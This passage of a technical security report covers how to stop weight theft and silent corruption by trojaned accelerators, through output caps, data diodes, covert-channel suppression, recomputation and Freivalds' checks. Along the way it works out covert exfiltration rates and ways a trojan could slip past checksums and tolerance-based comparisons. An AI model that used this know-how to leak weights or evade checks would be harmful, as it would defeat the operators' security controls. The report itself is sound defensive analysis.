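The cap works because model weights are large. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, so a thief limited to 50 GB a month would need 20 months to get all of it out. The cap averages 154 kilobits per second. The table compares this rate with 5 kilobits per second, which comes up again below for hidden channels.

| What leaves | At 50 GB a month | At 5 kilobits a second |
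|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 20 months | 51 years |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 10 months | 25 years |
| 70 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 6 weeks | 3.5 years |
| One 256-bit key | 2 milliseconds | 0.05 seconds |

A thief may not need to copy the whole model. RAND points out that models still perform decently with each weight shortened to 4 bits, and that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Together, these reductions would shrink the 1 TB model to 125 GB, which would take two and a half months to send under the cap. RAND therefore advises operators to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. An operator who follows this advice and still wants 20 months of protection has to lower the cap to 5 GB a month.

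At Level 4, RAND ties the limit to the size of the model, for example 5 percent of the weights per year across all network connections. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, one-twelfth of what the fixed Level 5 limit of 50 GB a month allows. Level 5 includes all the Level 4 rules, so both limits apply there, and the fixed limit is stricter only for models above 12 TB.

A limit on output has to cover all users combined, because a hostile accelerator runs everybody's jobs and could hide data in all their results. At Level 3, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of perhaps 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of about 50 accounts. These quotas restrain a dishonest researcher, but together they still allow about 50 GB of output a month.

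Software on a compromised machine can't reliably enforce a cap, so at Level 4 RAND asks for hardware limits such as low-bandwidth cables. A serial line running at 115,200 bits per second can carry at most 37 GB a month, whatever the computers at either end do. RAND also wants all outside connections to pass through very simple gateways that can't run arbitrary code. These could be FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase.

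A gateway's low speed is an advantage in case D, where one foundry has tampered with several types of chip. A gateway that passes 100 kilobits per second can use a chip from an old factory with no connection to the accelerator's foundry, whereas an encryptor on an 800-gigabit link needs fast, fairly modern circuits.

### When 32 bytes are enough

Limiting how much data can leave the data center doesn't protect a 256-bit encryption key, because even a channel of 5 kilobits per second can send one in about a twentieth of a second. An attacker who already has the ciphertext, perhaps from tapping a fiber between two buildings or copying an off-site backup of a checkpoint, needs only the key to decrypt it.

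Using more keys barely helps. If the operator cuts a 1 TB checkpoint into 1,000 pieces and encrypts each with its own key, the keys total 32 kilobytes, which would take 51 seconds to leak at 5 kilobits per second. It is safer to keep the ciphertext inside the boundary too, and to count every encrypted backup that leaves as if it were plaintext.

The model's architecture also takes little data to describe. RAND concentrates on weights partly because an engineer could memorize the architecture and leave with it.

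### One-way links and gateways that rebuild traffic

An isolated cluster still has to take in training data, and its operators usually want logs and measurements from it. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In an optical diode, the sending side has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving side has a sensor but no laser. Ordinary network transceivers contain both, so Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design for checking whether rival states obey an AI treaty, recommends leaving out the part each end doesn't need. Passive splitters on the fiber let the owner watch for light traveling the wrong way. Unlike an accelerator, a splitter can be simple enough for an inspector to check with a microscope, since it can be just two glass fibers fused together.

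An inward diode lets training data in and keeps weights from leaving through that link, but a message that triggers a trojan could still get in. An outward diode blocks such messages. RAND's Level 4 uses outward diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. Outward diodes don't limit how much data leaves, so they also need a cap on volume.

A hostile chip can also hide data in permitted messages. Suppose a cluster reports 1,000 readings, such as temperatures and training errors, every ten seconds at 32 bits each. That is 3.2 kilobits per second, and the chip could change the last digits of every reading without anybody noticing. A gateway that rounds each reading to 8 bits cuts the total to 0.8 kilobits per second. Similarly, Cankaya's design leaves timestamps out of certain messages because nobody can verify their final digits.

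The gateway can build a new packet instead of forwarding the one it receives. It reads the permitted content, discards the original packet, fills in the new headers in a standard way and sends the result at a time it sets itself. Converting the optical signal to an electrical one and back also removes anything a chip has hidden in the properties of the light.

A chip can also leak information through when it sends a message. If it can send the message at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, the timing can convey 10 bits. To counter this, Cankaya proposes releasing messages in batches or at random times. A gateway removes this channel completely if it sends batches of the same size at fixed intervals, adding dummy messages when it has too few real ones.

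A chip can still fail on purpose, and the missing or incorrect message then conveys at least one bit. Cankaya suggests investigating any device that exceeds a maximum number of faults. In a training cluster, where hardware fails every day, the operator would have to set this maximum fairly high to avoid constant false alarms.

Such gateways exist mainly as prototypes. Researchers at Rice University built the most advanced one that Cankaya knows of, a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has built the same functions into the fixed circuits of an FPGA, which would be harder to tamper with. A gateway based on a switch chip would also be a poor choice for an operator who distrusts switch chips.

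### A separately made chip at the only exit

A gateway can check the form and quantity of the output, but not whether it is correct. *TrustGuard*, a Princeton dissertation (Ghosh, 2017), proposes a simple chip, the Sentry, that checks correctness. In its model, called Containment Architecture with Verified Output (CAVO), every other component of the computer may be hostile. The Sentry sits on the only path to the outside and releases only the results of correctly executed, approved programs. A trusted factory makes the Sentry separately from the processor, possibly with technology a few generations old, and the circuit board is assembled in a trusted place so that no wire bypasses the Sentry.

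The check works as follows:

1. The processor runs the program and sends the Sentry the result of each instruction it completes, together with the data it fetched from memory.
2. The Sentry repeats each instruction with its own arithmetic circuits and compares the results.
3. It uses cryptographic checksums and version counters to verify that the processor hasn't altered the data from memory or substituted an older copy.
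4. It holds each output in a buffer until all the calculations behind it have passed.

A slower chip can keep up because it can check several instructions at once, even when one depends on another. If instruction 2 needs the result of instruction 1, the Sentry provisionally accepts the processor's answer to instruction 1 and checks both at the same time. If that answer was false, the check of instruction 1 fails and the output stays in the buffer.

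Ghosh simulated a single-core processor and altered it in a dozen ways, for example by making it multiply incorrectly or insert extra instructions. The Sentry detected the misbehavior. It ran at half the processor's clock speed. It slowed the processor by 8.5 percent on average when it checked up to four instructions at a time, and by 35.9 percent when it checked up to two.

These figures don't carry over to accelerators. Ghosh's simulated link between processor and Sentry carried 10 GB per second. An accelerator can do about a quadrillion operations per second, so sending even one byte per result would require a link 100,000 times faster, and the Sentry would need nearly as much arithmetic capacity as the accelerator. A training cluster could more realistically put a Sentry on a small computer that prepares the outgoing logs. The Sentry could then verify that the approved program produced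 the logs, but not that the numbers the accelerators supplied for them were correct.

The Sentry also doesn't restrict correct output. If the approved program exports a checkpoint, the Sentry lets it through, so the operator still needs a cap on outgoing data. Ghosh excludes covert channels, such as timing, and attacks that stop all output.

### Hidden radio, sound and power-line channels

Diodes, gateways and Sentries protect only the connections the operator knows about. Computers also emit radio waves and sound and cause small disturbances in their power supply. A hostile chip could vary these to send data to a receiver nearby. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of any such channel:

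C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the usable frequency range in hertz, and S and N are the signal and noise power at the receiver.

Weakening the signal achieves little while it is much stronger than the noise. At S/N = 1,000, the channel carries about ten bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, and halving the signal reduces this only to about nine. Once the signal is far weaker than the noise, the formula becomes approximately C = 1.44 × B × S/N, and each halving of the signal halves the rate. To limit a one-gigahertz channel to one kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or 62 decibels below it.

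*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, surveys defenses meant to hold hidden channels to single-digit kilobits per second. It combines measures that act on different parts of the formula. Shielding reduces S, filters narrow B, and jammers raise N by emitting noise. Sensors force the attacker to keep S low enough to avoid detection.

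The proposed shield against radio is a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with bends in the openings for cables, water and air. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, but AI racks need so much air and so many cables that this is hard to match. MIRI therefore proposes adding jammers inside the enclosure, where the metal also keeps their noise from disturbing equipment outside. The defender generates the noise and so can subtract it from what the sensors pick up, but the attacker can't predict it. In one experiment with ordinary radios, this subtraction reduced the noise by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000.

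Power cables are harder to filter because the supply current has to pass through. Commercial filters typically also pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. If a filter leaves 10 kilohertz of bandwidth and the signal is as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10 kilobits per second, and the 64 cables of an eight-rack group can carry 640 kilobits per second in total. MIRI again proposes adding noise that only the defender can subtract, which it expects to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

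Metal panels reflect nearly all airborne sound, and air gaps and vibration-damping mounts keep it from spreading through racks and floors. Sound can also travel through cooling water, so MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank to break the continuous column of water. Inspectors would look for hidden transmitters. If the attacker controls only the foundry, the chip can signal only through emissions from its package and circuit board, which should be weaker than a purpose-built transmitter's signal.

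Very low frequencies can pass through metal, but they carry little data because their bandwidth is small. MIRI cites a magnetic channel that carried 40 bits per second out of a metal cage over 1.5 meters. At that rate, sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 440 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take 6.4 seconds. Guards and a ban on personal devices near the racks help prevent such leaks, since somebody has to place a receiver within range.

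### How far to rely on the kilobit estimate

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections cost extra, and inspecting a sample of ten racks would disassemble or destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is based on three weeks of desk research without a prototype, and it leaves the cost of mass-produced power filters uncertain. Even if the parts cost several times more, they would still be cheap compared with the cluster. It is less certain that they would limit the channels to a few kilobits, because nobody has tested the complete design against an attacker.

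The survey also addresses a different problem, in which a state that has signed an AI treaty wants to secretly use its own data center for forbidden work. Such a state loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a thief who wants the weights may not care about being discovered after the theft. MIRI itself says that guarding a secret favors the attacker. In one respect, the cluster operator has an easier task because it controls the building, while a state cheating on a treaty owns the building and can dig tunnels or hide cables in the walls.

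A common-cause compromise also weakens the estimate. The kilobit limit applies to each enclosure, so if every accelerator is hostile, every enclosure can leak a different part of the model at the same time. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs, with 72 in a rack, fills 29 eight-rack enclosures. At 5 kilobits per second each, they leak a total of 145 kilobits per second. Leaking the 70-billion-parameter model then takes 45 days instead of three and a half years, and leaking the trillion-parameter model takes 21 months instead of 51 years. The operator would need another shield around the whole building, or a much lower limit for each enclosure.

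### Where output caps become expensive

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about output caps. Some called them "an incredibly useful prevention tool" that hardly restricts legitimate work. Others thought caps were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

How much of a burden the 50 GB monthly cap imposes depends on what the cluster does, so both sides can be right. A training run mostly produces logs until it is finished, and 50 GB a month is plenty for those. A cluster that serves customers has to send out the text it generates. At four bytes per token, 50 GB is 12.5 billion tokens a month, or about 4,800 per second. MIRI assumes that a single GPU may serve thousands of tokens per second, so a few busy GPUs would use up the allowance. For serving, RAND proposes sealed devices that run the model but can't output its weights, though it knew of no existing implementation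 in 2024. It also exempts the transfer of finished weights into these devices from the monthly cap.

The doubts about effectiveness are stronger for small models, and RAND concedes that caps may become unworkable if much smaller models acquire dangerous capabilities. For a terabyte-scale model in training, a cap with a large safety margin looks worthwhile, as long as the operator doesn't rely on it to protect keys.

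A cap is hardest to meet when training spans several sites. One copy of the gradient in the Llama example is 810 GB, which would take 16 months to leave a building under the limit of 50 GB a month. Even if two sites exchanged gradients only once a day, each would send 24 TB a month, so a cap this small can't apply to each site separately. RAND's Level 4 rules allow the boundary to enclose anything from a single device to a whole data center, and an operator with several sites would have to draw one boundary around all of them, including the cables between them.

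The cap then no longer covers those cables, so a leaked key would expose any traffic an outsider had recorded from them. Separate encryptors from an unaffected foundry reduce this risk because they keep the keys away from the accelerators. Cankaya expects the traffic-cleaning gateways to slow the latency-sensitive traffic between accelerators, which makes them hard to use on such a link. Cankaya also concludes that monitoring a training run may require a perimeter as large as the whole cluster, which is much easier to guard if the cluster is on a single site.

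## Repeating computations on different chips and comparing the results

Operators can defend against a chip that returns wrong numbers by repeating its calculations on another chip and comparing the results. A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect against wrong numbers, because the damage they cause stays inside the cluster and ends up in the weights. Operators already repeat some calculations this way because ordinary chips also make mistakes without reporting them.

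### How often chips make silent errors

Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of the Llama 3 run, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but it includes only errors that stopped the job.

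Faults also appear in chips that have been in use for some time. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Only a quarter of the company's confirmed faults appeared in testing before deployment, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. When engineers reran the computations that had raised the alarm, some GPUs gave wrong results every time and others about once in 100 million tries.

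Ma and colleagues tested how such errors affect a model by training identical models on 15 defective servers from a cloud provider and on a healthy server. On the worst server, the error in the gradient reached 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. The training loss, which engineers usually watch, stayed almost identical to the healthy server's, although the weights drifted steadily apart. Most models fine-tuned on the defective servers performed normally, but one had a burst of errors near the end of its run and scored zero on a question-answering test.

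*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in Nvidia's H100 and injected the resulting errors into 7,664 training runs of small GPT-2 models. Depending on the number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of the normal perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The rest crashed or produced worse models, sometimes without warning. Some models with near-normal perplexity still did worse on other tests.

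Errors in the weight gradients did little harm in these runs because the 16 GPUs averaged their gradients, which cut one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Errors in activations weren't diluted this way. But only one GPU was faulty at a time in the experiment. If every GPU made the same error, averaging wouldn't reduce it.

### Checks that operators already run

Cloud providers test servers before customers use them. The provider studied by Ma and colleagues runs stress tests and a short training job whose correct results it already knows. It tests each server again when a customer returns it. Such tests miss many faults. Lei and colleagues report a detection rate of about 70 percent for vendor diagnostics, while Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that synthetic tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. The two figures probably describe different tests, but either one implies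 that a large cluster goes into service with some faulty chips.

Training software commonly checks for values that are infinite or not numbers, but this doesn't catch errors that produce plausible numbers. ByteDance therefore built a system called AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues describe. It checks selected calculations using little computation. When a result looks suspicious, it has an idle GPU repeat the calculation and compares the two results bit by bit. To save memory, many training programs already discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass, so AEGIS can compare short fingerprints of the two versions. The system slowed training by 0.86 percent. After ByteDance deployed it, other methods found only one error that it had missed.

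A second ByteDance system, SDCHunter, repeats work on a larger scale, but only after something has gone wrong. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same training data, and compares hashes of their results at the boundaries between pipeline stages. A difference shows which stage contains the faulty GPU. Engineers can then remove the affected machines and resume training while SDCHunter replays the bad step layer by layer to find which chip is the faulty one. Zheng and colleagues report that it has resolved 40 incidents.

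### Errors that an attacker designs

Repeating a computation works well for catching accidental defects because they are erratic and rare. In all 18 AEGIS incidents, the error didn't always recur when the faulty GPU ran the same program again, so even a rerun on the same chip could reveal it. But a trojan triggered by particular data could make the same change each time, so the two wrong results would match.

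If one device in a thousand is accidentally faulty, two chips picked at random will both be faulty in about one pair in a million, and comparing their results would miss the error only if both gave the same wrong answer. In case C, both chips in every pair are bad, so SDCHunter would find no difference between two halves of a cluster that give the same wrong answer.

Tests before deployment are also weaker against an attacker, who can add a counter that keeps the trojan dormant for the first 1,000 hours of operation, far longer than any stress test. A trojan can also act only once, and engineers who replay the step will then find nothing wrong.

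### Duplication, voting and sampling

An operator can choose among three amounts of repetition. The last column applies each to a cluster of 16,384 accelerators, assuming that the checking chips are as fast as the chips they check.

| Method | What happens after a wrong result | Extra computation | Extra accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | The results differ, but nobody knows which is right | About 100% | 16,384 |
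| Triplication with voting | Two correct results outvote the wrong one, and work continues | About 200% | 32,768 |
| Sampled recomputation | The results differ if the operation is in the sample | The sampled share, such as 1% | 164 |

Few operators would pay for a second cluster that adds nothing to the model's performance, so sampling is the realistic option for most of the work. If the operator rechecks a random share q of all operations and an attacker corrupts k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

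P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a random 1 percent of computations are repeated (q = 1 percent), the chance of catching at least one of 300 false results (k = 300) is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. If there is only one false result (k = 1), the chance of catching it is 1 percent. Sampling therefore works well against an attack that needs many false results, but poorly against an attack that needs only a single well-placed one.

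Cankaya also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate that 300 random checks without a mismatch give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of operations are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the cluster, but a larger cluster can produce more false results without exceeding the limit. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a billion operations produce a million false results.

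Ma and colleagues suggest a form of sampling that fits easily into data-parallel training. The operator adds a shadow replica that processes the same text as one of the real replicas in each step, and compares the two gradients. In the Llama example, with eight replicas, adding a ninth requires 12.5 percent more hardware and rechecks an eighth of the work. If one replica returns a false gradient in a single step, the operator has a 12.5 percent chance of catching it. After 23 such steps, the chance of having caught at least one is 95 percent.

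Sampling works only if the accelerators can't predict which computations the operator will recheck. The operator should choose after the accelerator has delivered its result, or at least a hash of it, using random numbers from a chip made by a different foundry. If the same foundry made both chips, it could weaken the random number generator, as in the dopant trojan of Becker and colleagues, so that its accelerators could predict the checks and behave correctly for them. The operator also has to store the inputs until it has chosen what to recheck, and keep older checkpoints until the checks are complete, since a mismatch may reveal an error that has already affected the weights.

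A mismatch alone isn't enough to identify its cause. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has an accidental incident about once a week, so engineers who find one more will probably blame a defect and replace the GPU. Before replacing it, they should check for a trojan by repeating the operation on several other chips of the same type and on one of a different type. If only the original chip was wrong, a defect is the likely cause. If all chips of one type produce the same result but the other type produces a different one, the cause could be a software bug or a trojan, and engineers should suspect every chip of the original type.

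### Why healthy chips give different results

This procedure assumes that healthy chips of different types give the same answer, but they often don't. Computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. A chip that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gets 256, because each step gives 257, which rounds to 256, while a chip that adds the two ones first gets 258.

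An accelerator splits a long sum among thousands of arithmetic units, and how it does so varies by chip model. Chip models also differ in precision, since many multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in a longer format before rounding. Software adds further differences. A kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the accelerator, may divide the same matrix into different blocks depending on the chip and batch size. An all-reduce can add gradients in whatever order they arrive.

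Among chips of one type, the operator can remove these differences with little slowdown. SDCHunter requires fixed random seeds, kernels that always add in the same order, and a fixed order of communication. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed step time by at most 0.01 percent. Ma and colleagues got identical results from all 15 of their healthy servers. Unfortunately, chips of one type would also share a trojan.

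### Fixed order or a tolerance

Verde, a 2025 system, extends exact comparison to different chips. According to Cankaya, it controls the order of floating-point operations and uses 32-bit precision, and it produced bit-identical language model outputs on several Nvidia GPUs. This addresses the technical problem of matching results across chips better than the security problem of untrusted chips, because Nvidia designed all of the GPUs. Verde also slows the main run, which has to follow the same rules as the check, because accelerators are much slower at 32-bit arithmetic than at the 16-bit arithmetic they normally use for training.

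Cankaya's approach leaves the main run almost unchanged. The operator records the chip model, software versions, batch sizes and division of work, and the checking machine then uses a software emulator to reproduce the original order of additions and rounding. The checker can be a different kind of processor, as a defense against trojans requires. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but only for running the finished model, not for training it. The emulator is slow because he didn't optimize it, so at present it suits small samples.

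The alternative is to accept results that differ by less than a set tolerance. DiFR, which Cankaya also describes, does this by comparing a model's outputs statistically, so it doesn't require identical arithmetic. A tolerance makes it easier to use different chips, but it has to be wide enough to allow for normal rounding, so it can miss small faults. A bit-by-bit comparison exposed all 15 of the defective servers that Ma and colleagues studied, but 12 of them would have passed at every step under a check that only required each gradient to be within 2 percent of the correct one.

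A hostile chip could use the tolerance to hide data in the last digits of its results. With one free bit per value, the 405 billion values of the Llama gradient could carry about 50 gigabytes in every step, which is RAND's entire monthly allowance for outgoing data. The hidden data would still need a route out of the cluster.

A trojan could also push results in a chosen direction while keeping each one within the tolerance. Ordinary rounding errors are random and mostly cancel out, so over n steps they add up to about √n times one error. Errors that always push the same way add up to n times one error. After 10,000 steps, the total is 10,000 times one error instead of about 100 times. The operator can look for such a bias by averaging the differences over many checks. But a trojan that acts only on certain inputs would barely change the average, so exact comparison is worth a considerable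 slowdown in sampled checks.

### Processors that vote

Researchers have built a few small systems on the assumption that some of the processors in them contain active trojans. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012), from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, arranges 30 processor cores in ten banks of three. The three cores in a bank run the same program at the same time. Whenever they try to read or write memory, a trusted circuit compares their requests and carries out any request that at least two of the cores made. If all three requests differ, it resets the cores. The trusted circuitry for all ten banks together used less than half as much logic as a single core.

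Voting protects the results, but all three cores still see the data and could leak it through a hidden channel. The system also moves the program from one bank to another, so that each core sees only fragments of the data. In a test that expanded an encryption key, no core saw more than 32 consecutive bits of the expanded key. Voting alone required three times as many cores but did not slow the program. Moving it between banks 44 times made it run about 2.3 times slower.

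The program continued correctly when the researchers made one core in a bank misbehave, but the false request went through when they changed two cores in the same way. The prototype's 30 cores were identical copies of one design on a single chip, so it would have had no protection against a trojan in that design. The researchers intended a real system to use processors from independent designers and factories, and argued correctly that the voting mechanism works the same way with those as with identical cores.

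*Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2013) describes a pool of commercial processors with widely different architectures. Such processors don't make the same memory requests at the same moment, so a trusted circuit can't compare every request. Instead, the processors exchange messages in a common format through a shared message box, and the system votes on those messages. An accelerator cluster could similarly compare the results of whole layers or training steps.

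*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (Hasan, Cruz et al., 2021) describes a way to compare results using only one processor. A program is compiled into several versions that give the same result but use different sequences of instructions. The processor runs two versions and compares their results. If they differ, it runs a third and takes the majority result. A trojan with a rare trigger will probably activate in only one version. In tests on a small processor, the method handled most trojans that caused a temporary error. It misses a trojan that corrupts both versions in the same way, and it may miss one in the cache memory, because both versions can trigger it.

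An accelerator could similarly double every number in one matrix before repeating a multiplication. In floating-point formats this changes only the exponents, so the new result should be exactly twice the old one unless a number becomes too large. Doubling takes little computation and can disturb triggers that depend on exact values, but not ones that depend on a date or a count of operations.

Myst, a design from 2017, uses more than a hundred commercial security chips to protect cryptographic keys. Threshold cryptography divides a key into shares held by different chips, which can decrypt or sign together without any of them having the whole key. This added less than 1 percent to the computation for both tasks, and adding chips increases the number an attacker must compromise. A training cluster could use such a device to generate the keys for its link encryption. Training a model this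 way would add far more computation, because the method relies on mathematical properties of signatures and decryption, and many operations in a neural network are harder to split between chips.

### Checking on machines that different parties trust

The 2026 treaty-verification design by Cankaya of MIRI applies the same idea to whole AI workloads. The data center records its work, and the inspectors pick random samples to repeat. Neither state trusts the other's chips, so three small clusters inside the data center recompute each sample. One belongs to the operator, one to the inspecting state and one to a third party, and each has separate hardware, software and suppliers. Optical splitters send the clusters identical inputs. A result leaves the building only if all three agree, and any disagreement starts an investigation.

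Each party may still need fast accelerators that it can't fully trust. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an executor, which does the heavy arithmetic, and an instructor, a small trusted computer that controls it. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but withholds the result that the data center claimed, so a hostile executor can't simply return it. The instructor only has to compare the two results, which a simple chip from an older factory can do.

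Withholding the claimed result from the executor doesn't help if a foundry attack has put the same trojan in the executor and the original accelerator, because the executor will make the same error without needing to know the answer. Every method from duplication to Cankaya's three clusters therefore depends on at least one checker that doesn't carry the same trojan. An accelerator of another type meets this condition in case C, but it may not in case D, because the same foundry may have made both types.

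Using chips with different designs still makes the attack harder in case D. The foundry would have to alter two unrelated circuits so that they return the same false result, bit for bit, on the same input, or the comparison would show a difference. Either way, the chip that compares the results must come from another foundry, because otherwise the attacker could make it report that everything matches.

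The safest checker is a chip from an unaffected foundry, but such a chip may be much slower than a leading accelerator. If it is 20 times slower, rechecking 1 percent of the work of 16,384 accelerators would take about 3,300 of these chips, compared with 164 if they were equally fast. Algebraic checks can greatly reduce this number for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, because they verify a product without recomputing it.

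## Checking matrix products without repeating them

Algebraic checks let a slow chip from an older, unaffected factory verify far more matrix products than it could recompute.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published the method in 1977. Suppose an accelerator receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The checker draws a vector r of n random numbers and then takes these steps:

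1. It multiplies B by r to get the vector Br.
2. It multiplies A by that vector to get A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r to get Cr.
4. It rejects C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n², while the full product takes n³ by the usual method. In exact arithmetic, the check never rejects a correct product.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (2, 3), the checker gets Br = (28, 38) and A(Br) = (104, 236). Cr is (104, 239), which differs from A(Br), so the checker rejects C.

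The checker would have missed the error if the second number in r had been 0. To bound this risk, let D = C − AB and take a row of D with a nonzero entry. Whatever the other numbers in r are, the row's product with r is zero for at most one value of the number that multiplies this entry. If the checker draws each number from s equally likely values, it misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/s. With k independent vectors, the bound is 1/sᵏ.

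The bound covers any wrong product, including one a trojan constructs to pass the check, as long as the accelerator can't predict r. A trojan with access to r = (2, 3) could add 3 to the 43 and subtract 2 from the 50. The second row of C would then be (46, 48), and Cr would still be (104, 236). *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes A, B and C before the checker draws its vectors. A checker can also draw the vectors earlier and keep them secret. Either way, it needs a random number generator that the accelerator's foundry didn't make.

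Comparing the outputs of two accelerators won't reveal a trojan they share, because both return the same wrong matrix. Freivalds' check would still reject that matrix. The check therefore works in case C even if every accelerator is compromised, and in case D if the checker comes from an unaffected foundry.

### The cost of moving the matrices

For n = 16,384, the product takes about 8.8 trillion operations, counting additions as well as multiplications. The check takes about 1.6 billion, some 5,500 times fewer. But the checker also has to read all three matrices, which at two bytes per entry come to 1.6 GB. Over a 50 GB/s link, that takes 32 milliseconds, whereas an accelerator doing 10¹⁵ operations per second finishes the product in about 9. The link is the bottleneck, and small matrices make it worse:

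| Matrix size n | Time for the product | Operations saved by the check | Link speed needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.14 ms | 1,400-fold | 730 GB/s |
| 16,384 | 8.8 ms | 5,500-fold | 180 GB/s |
| 65,536 | 560 ms | 22,000-fold | 46 GB/s |

One remedy is to check only a sample of the products. At n = 16,384, a checker with a 50 GB/s link can keep up with about 27 percent of one accelerator's products. If it chooses them at random after the accelerator has returned its results, it has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of ten false products. If only one product is false, the chance of catching it is 27 percent.

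With Freivalds' check, a single chip 20 times slower than an accelerator could do the arithmetic needed to check 1 percent of the work of 16,384 accelerators. Recomputing that work would take 3,300 such chips. However, the sampled matrices would arrive at 30 TB/s, which would fill 600 links of 50 GB/s, so the operator would need about 600 checkers, though each could be a very simple chip.

The checker can also avoid reading the same matrix repeatedly. A layer that multiplies its inputs X by weights W needs one product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each product involves three matrices, but the three products together involve only six different ones. If the checker draws its vectors in advance and keeps them secret, it can read each matrix once, which lowers the link speed it needs from 180 to about 120 GB/s.

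A checker built into the accelerator's memory would avoid the link. At 5 terabytes per second, a plausible speed for current high-bandwidth memory, reading the three matrices takes 0.3 milliseconds, or about 4 percent of the time the multiplication takes. But a memory manufacturer would have to build the checker, and the operator would have to find out which foundry made that part of the memory. The checker would also miss matrices that never leave the accelerator chip, such as the large tables of scores that fast attention software keeps there to save time.

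*Maverick* (2026) points out that checking a matrix–vector product this way takes about as much work as computing it. This limit matters more for using a model than for training it, because a model that generates text for one user, one token at a time, mostly computes such products, while training processes many tokens at once.

### Checksums inside the accelerator

Algorithm-based fault tolerance, a related method that Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, targets accidental errors. The chip adds a row of column sums to A and a column of row sums to B. In the example above, the extra row is (4, 6) and the extra column is (11, 15). The enlarged product then includes the expected row sums of C, 41 and 93, and its expected column sums, 62 and 72. If the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50, the sums of the second row and second column are both 1 too high, so the chip can locate and correct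 the error.

Recent work adapts such checksums to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *FT-Transformer* (2025) computes them on the GPU's matrix units for attention and feed-forward layers, and *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) builds them into attention hardware.

A trojan can defeat these checks in two ways. If the same accelerator calculates and compares the checksums, the trojan can report that they match. Even if a trojan-free chip compares them, the trojan's designer knows which sums that chip will check. The trojan could return the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), in which all four entries are wrong but every row and column has the correct sum. Checking the row sums is the same as Freivalds' check with a vector of ones, which an attacker knows in advance.

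Checksums also miss many accidental errors because rounding creates small mismatches even on healthy chips, so small mismatches have to be ignored. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured 80 million row mismatches on a healthy GPU using bfloat16 numbers and set a threshold intended to give one false alarm per million products. He then flipped single bits in the results. The check caught 76 percent of flips in the exponent, which sets a number's magnitude, but none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest digits. Ma and colleagues found that checksums couldn't reliably detect corruption on real defective servers. According to Khosla, the checksums failed on 14 of the 15.

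### A slow trusted chip and a fast untrusted one

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues developed the idea of using an old-fashioned chip to check an advanced one whose foundry might be hostile. In their design, an advanced foundry makes the fast chip, called the prover, and a trusted factory makes the slow one, the verifier. They also considered comparing chips from two advanced foundries, but so few exist that the two might collude.

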